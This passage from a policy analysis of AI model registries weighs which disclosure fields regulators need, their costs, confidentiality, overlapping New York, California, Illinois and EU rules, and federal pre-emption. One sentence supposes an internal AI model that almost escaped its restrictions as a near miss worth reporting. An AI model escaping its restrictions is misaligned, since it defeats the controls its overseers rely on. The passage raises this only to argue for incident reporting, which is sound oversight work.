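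SIIA also objected to sending sensitive information by email, as BIS's draft told companies to do with their quarterly notices. It warned that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately gives little protection against an attacker with access to the inbox. It wanted BIS to keep the information on an isolated system. New York uses an online portal.

Regulators also need staff to read the filings. Suppose ten large developers each send New York four internal-use summaries a year, and an official needs 40 hours to study and follow up on each one. That is 1,600 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. Expertise is a bigger constraint than hours, since one person is unlikely to understand hacking tests, virus genomes and reinforcement learning. DIGIT appointed its first full-time employee, a deputy director for the RAISE Act, in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers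 Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Specialists elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services were already working on the law, and the office expected more staff within months.

Developers also pay for this work. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the department charges large developers "pro rata shares" of all the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. The section doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. If the office cost $4 million a year and eight developers paid equally, each would pay $500,000, five times the assumed cost of quarterly filing.

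### Which decision would change

One way to judge a registry field is to ask which decision a regulator would make differently after reading the entry. The regulator must have the power to make that decision, and the entry must not be obvious beforehand.

Training compute passes this test because it can determine whether a law applies. New York's requirement to list a model's languages mostly fails, since it is hard to name a decision DIGIT would change if it learned that Lumen, Northlight's model, also works in Norwegian. Whether an item passes can depend on the regulator's powers. If Lumen's hacking score doubled, the European Commission could order its own evaluation, but DIGIT has no express power to do so. If the score appeared in an internal-use summary, DIGIT could send the summary to a cybersecurity agency, and the New York State Senate's text requires DIGIT to consider telling the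 Attorney General.

BIS named some of its decisions in advance: whether the government should stimulate the development of particular models, whether the defence industry could rely on existing ones, and whether the country needed more protection against dangerous abilities.

Comparing the cost of a filing with the harm it might prevent is less helpful for choosing fields. Suppose a filing costs $25,000 to prepare and $4,000 to read. It would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 34,000 chance of preventing an incident that caused $1 billion in damage, New York's threshold for catastrophic property damage. Nobody can estimate such a small chance reliably, and the same calculation would justify almost any question on the form.

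The ratings below are rough judgements. Cost means the cost of reporting facts that the developer already has, except where the table states otherwise.

| Field | Decision it could change | Cost | Sensitivity | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal name and contacts | Whom to call after an incident or take to court | Low | Low | Slow |
| Owners and controllers | Whether a revenue threshold applies; whether to investigate foreign influence | Medium | Medium | Slow |
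| Model name, version and status | Which model to investigate after an incident | Low | Low | Fast |
| Training compute and its inputs | Whether the law applies; which entries to check first | Low | Medium | With each version |
| Parameters and architecture | Whether to question the compute figure | Low | High | With each major version |
| Data amount and type | Whether to ask for biology or chemistry tests | Low | Medium | Medium |
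| Data sources | Whether to investigate privacy, copyright or copying from a rival | High | High | Medium |
| Capability test results | Whether to warn hospitals or power companies, or request more tests | Medium; high if the developer must run new tests | High for hazardous details | Fast |
| Compute location | Which sites to inspect or protect | Low | High | Medium |
| Weight security | Whether to press for better protection | Medium | Very high | Medium |
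| Access, tools and safeguards | Whether a changed product needs new tests | Medium | Medium | Fast |
| Release plans | When to schedule tests and warnings | Low | High until release | Fast |
| Monitoring after release | Whether to question the safeguards | Medium | Medium | Fast |
| Internal use | Whether to examine a model before release | Medium | High | Fast |
| Incidents and near misses | Whether to alert other developers | Medium | High until fixed | Irregular |

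When a field is updated should depend on how quickly it changes. Regular checks suit fields that change slowly, such as ownership, but a regulator that learns about a new tool six months late has probably learned too late for the relevant decision. If a field is highly sensitive, the registry should limit who can read it or ask a narrower question. For example, officials who want to check a compute figure need the number of active parameters but not a diagram of the network.

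Several optional fields in the 2024 design, such as the number of employees and the stock exchange listing, are of little use to regulators. A regulator can usually look up this information, and few decisions about a model depend on it.

### How much a registry should ask for

McKernon and colleagues' first design principle is that a registry should be minimal, requiring only the information needed for its stated purposes, most of which should already exist. The best argument for this approach is that a very demanding registry may never open, while officials can add fields to one that already works. SIIA similarly warned in its comments on the BIS rule that an overwhelming volume of data could make the information less valuable to BIS. McKernon and colleagues also expect a small registry to help the public sector develop the skills to understand AI.

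Their list is less minimal than it sounds, since the summary of their design covers 11 kinds of information, from the model's open-source status to its security.

Kolt and colleagues favour much broader reporting, in which developers would describe current and upcoming training runs, including training objectives, along with usage trends and near misses. They expect this to make government and industry more aware of risks, encourage developers to adopt safer practices, and help policymakers respond to new dangers. They point out that AI has often caught regulators off guard. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act, for example, didn't mention foundation models, the large general-purpose models that later became a central concern. A decision test applied at that time might have removed fields that officials later needed.

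Broader reporting could capture near misses. A public database of AI incidents held more than 2,000 reports, but these covered only tangible harms from deployed systems. An internal model that almost escaped its restrictions wouldn't appear there, even though other developers could learn from the incident. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing information about risks only with developers that contribute their own, so that each company gets something back for the work of reporting.

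Kolt and colleagues also say that the officials who receive the information must be impartial and able to protect it, understand it and act on it. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments will need to develop.

Guha and colleagues argue that compliance with a rule should be reasonably likely to reduce a particular harm at a feasible cost, and that an agency must have the capacity to carry the rule out. They doubt that governments have this capacity. Harms can also be overestimated. In 2010, for example, a breakthrough in synthetic biology led to a congressional hearing and fears of home-made viruses, but amateur biology turned out to be far more benign. Guha and colleagues see a similar pattern in the response to an MIT exercise in which chatbots gave students information about causing a pandemic, since browsing Wikipedia produced much the same pointers. If the information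 is already public, controls on laboratories and suppliers might do more good than a registry of AI models.

The Wikipedia comparison is now weak for hacking, because GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit new software flaws, which an encyclopedia can't do. The argument about capacity still holds for an office that is only starting to hire. Even so, Guha and colleagues encourage policymakers to gather information about emerging risks, for example through reports of adverse events.

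The BIS proposal contained a good compromise. A company would first send a short notice, and BIS would reply with more detailed questions. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A registry could use a short standard entry and give officials the same power to ask for more. Officials would spend most of their time on models that worried them, and could ask about risks that the form's designers had not foreseen.

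An agency could abuse this power by asking every company for everything, so it should have to state which decision each extra question would inform. That would also meet SIIA's demand for a narrower survey. But officials can ask good questions about a model only if they know it exists, so the registry must still include a short standard entry for each model in internal use.

Groups concerned with AI safety wanted BIS to keep or expand its rule. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supports quarterly reporting and urges Congress to authorize it explicitly. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, recommends fuller reports on red-teaming and safety practices, a confidential channel for workers, and a register of large collections of chips. The channel and the register would help officials check developers'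 answers, so they may be more useful than asking developers more questions.

### What disclosure has changed so far

The EU's public summaries of training data provide some evidence that disclosure can change an official decision. When the AI Office sent its formal requests in August 2026, officials used the missing summaries to decide whom to contact. This is evidence that a disclosure rule helps officials find companies that don't disclose, but not that it makes models safer.

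New York's legislature also concluded that voluntary disclosure wasn't enough. It acknowledged in the Act's findings that major developers already publish safety frameworks, but said that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. Mandatory reports should at least be easier to compare, although New York's broad categories allow vague answers.

Confidential reporting is harder to assess. BIS sent a mandatory survey to AI companies in January 2024, before it proposed the quarterly rule. The law generally prohibits BIS from publishing the answers, so outsiders can't judge what officials learned or whether they used the answers.

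A registry office could address this without revealing any company's secrets by publishing, each year, how many times each field had led to a question, test, warning or correction. DIGIT could include these numbers in its annual report to the governor and legislature, which may cover any information the office considers relevant to frontier model safety. After a few years, it could remove fields that nobody had used. It should be careful about removing fields that change developers' behaviour, even if officials rarely act on the answers. A question about biological tests, for instance, may lead a developer to run them.

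### Filing the same facts in several places

From January 2027, large developers will face overlapping rules in New York, California and Illinois, and many must also comply with the EU's. Developers will have to repeat less work than this overlap suggests, because California and New York require the same safety frameworks and transparency reports, and New York accepts a system card that contains the required facts. Most of the extra work comes from requirements that differ, such as New York's disclosure statement, Illinois's audits and the EU's longer reports.

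The Paypers points out that incidents must be reported within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. If Northlight confirmed a critical incident at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027, New York's report would be due at 9 a.m. on 4 March and California's on 16 March. Northlight could report to New York first, then send California the same facts, with any corrections, up to 12 days later. The 72-hour deadline is demanding, but the second report should take little extra work.

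New York's Act also lets DIGIT designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the Act's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard and send DIGIT copies of its federal reports. If the developer then breaks the federal standard, it also violates the Act.

This procedure covers only incident reports and only federal rules, so DIGIT can't use it to accept a California filing or an EU Model Report. The Act's duties also apply in addition to those under other laws, so filing elsewhere doesn't excuse a developer from filing in New York.

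A common form could save much more. Suppose four governments each had a different form that took 83 hours, for a total of 333 hours and $100,000. With one common form and ten hours of local additions for each of the other three governments, the total would be 113 hours, or about $34,000. These figures are illustrative, since no common form exists. SIIA urged BIS to coordinate with the EU's Code of Practice, then still in preparation.

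A common form would need common definitions. SIIA recommended that BIS follow the principles for calculating training compute agreed on by members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Governments that preferred their own counting rules could still share a form if developers reported each part of the training compute total separately. Confidential answers would have to go in separate attachments, because information that one government protects might be open to public records requests in another jurisdiction.

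### Federal pre-emption in late 2026

Congress could remove some of the duplication by overriding state laws with federal law, known as pre-emption. In July 2025, however, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a three-year version that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed in June 2026. That month, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze. One of them, Doug Fiefia of Utah, later called three years "a lifetime in AI", as Keith reported.

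Under Trahan's November outline, the FRONTIER Act would preempt only weaker state laws. That would do little to reduce duplication, since New York could probably keep its 72-hour deadline. A state law with a shorter deadline would also be difficult to compare with a federal law that required more detailed reports. If Congress passed incident-reporting rules as strict as New York's, however, DIGIT could recognize them under its existing procedure.

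The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without new legislation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law in this way.

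Political pressure can stop a state bill even without pre-emption. Fiefia's bill in Utah would have used the same compute threshold as New York's law and required the largest developers to publish safety plans. It passed a House committee without opposition but died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

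Broad federal pre-emption of state laws became less likely after the November elections. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, and the leading House bill is already moving towards protecting stronger state laws. But the parties haven't settled on a federal standard, so developers can't yet plan for a single filing.

Supporters of pre-emption cite an estimate from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is almost no help in judging the cost of a frontier registry. CCIA's president also argues that inconsistent rules are especially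 expensive for small businesses. This is a fair concern about some consumer laws, but New York's registration rule doesn't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

DIGIT can reduce the paperwork without waiting for Congress, because it decides the form of New York's disclosure statement. It could accept a file that a developer had prepared for another government, with a page added for anything missing.
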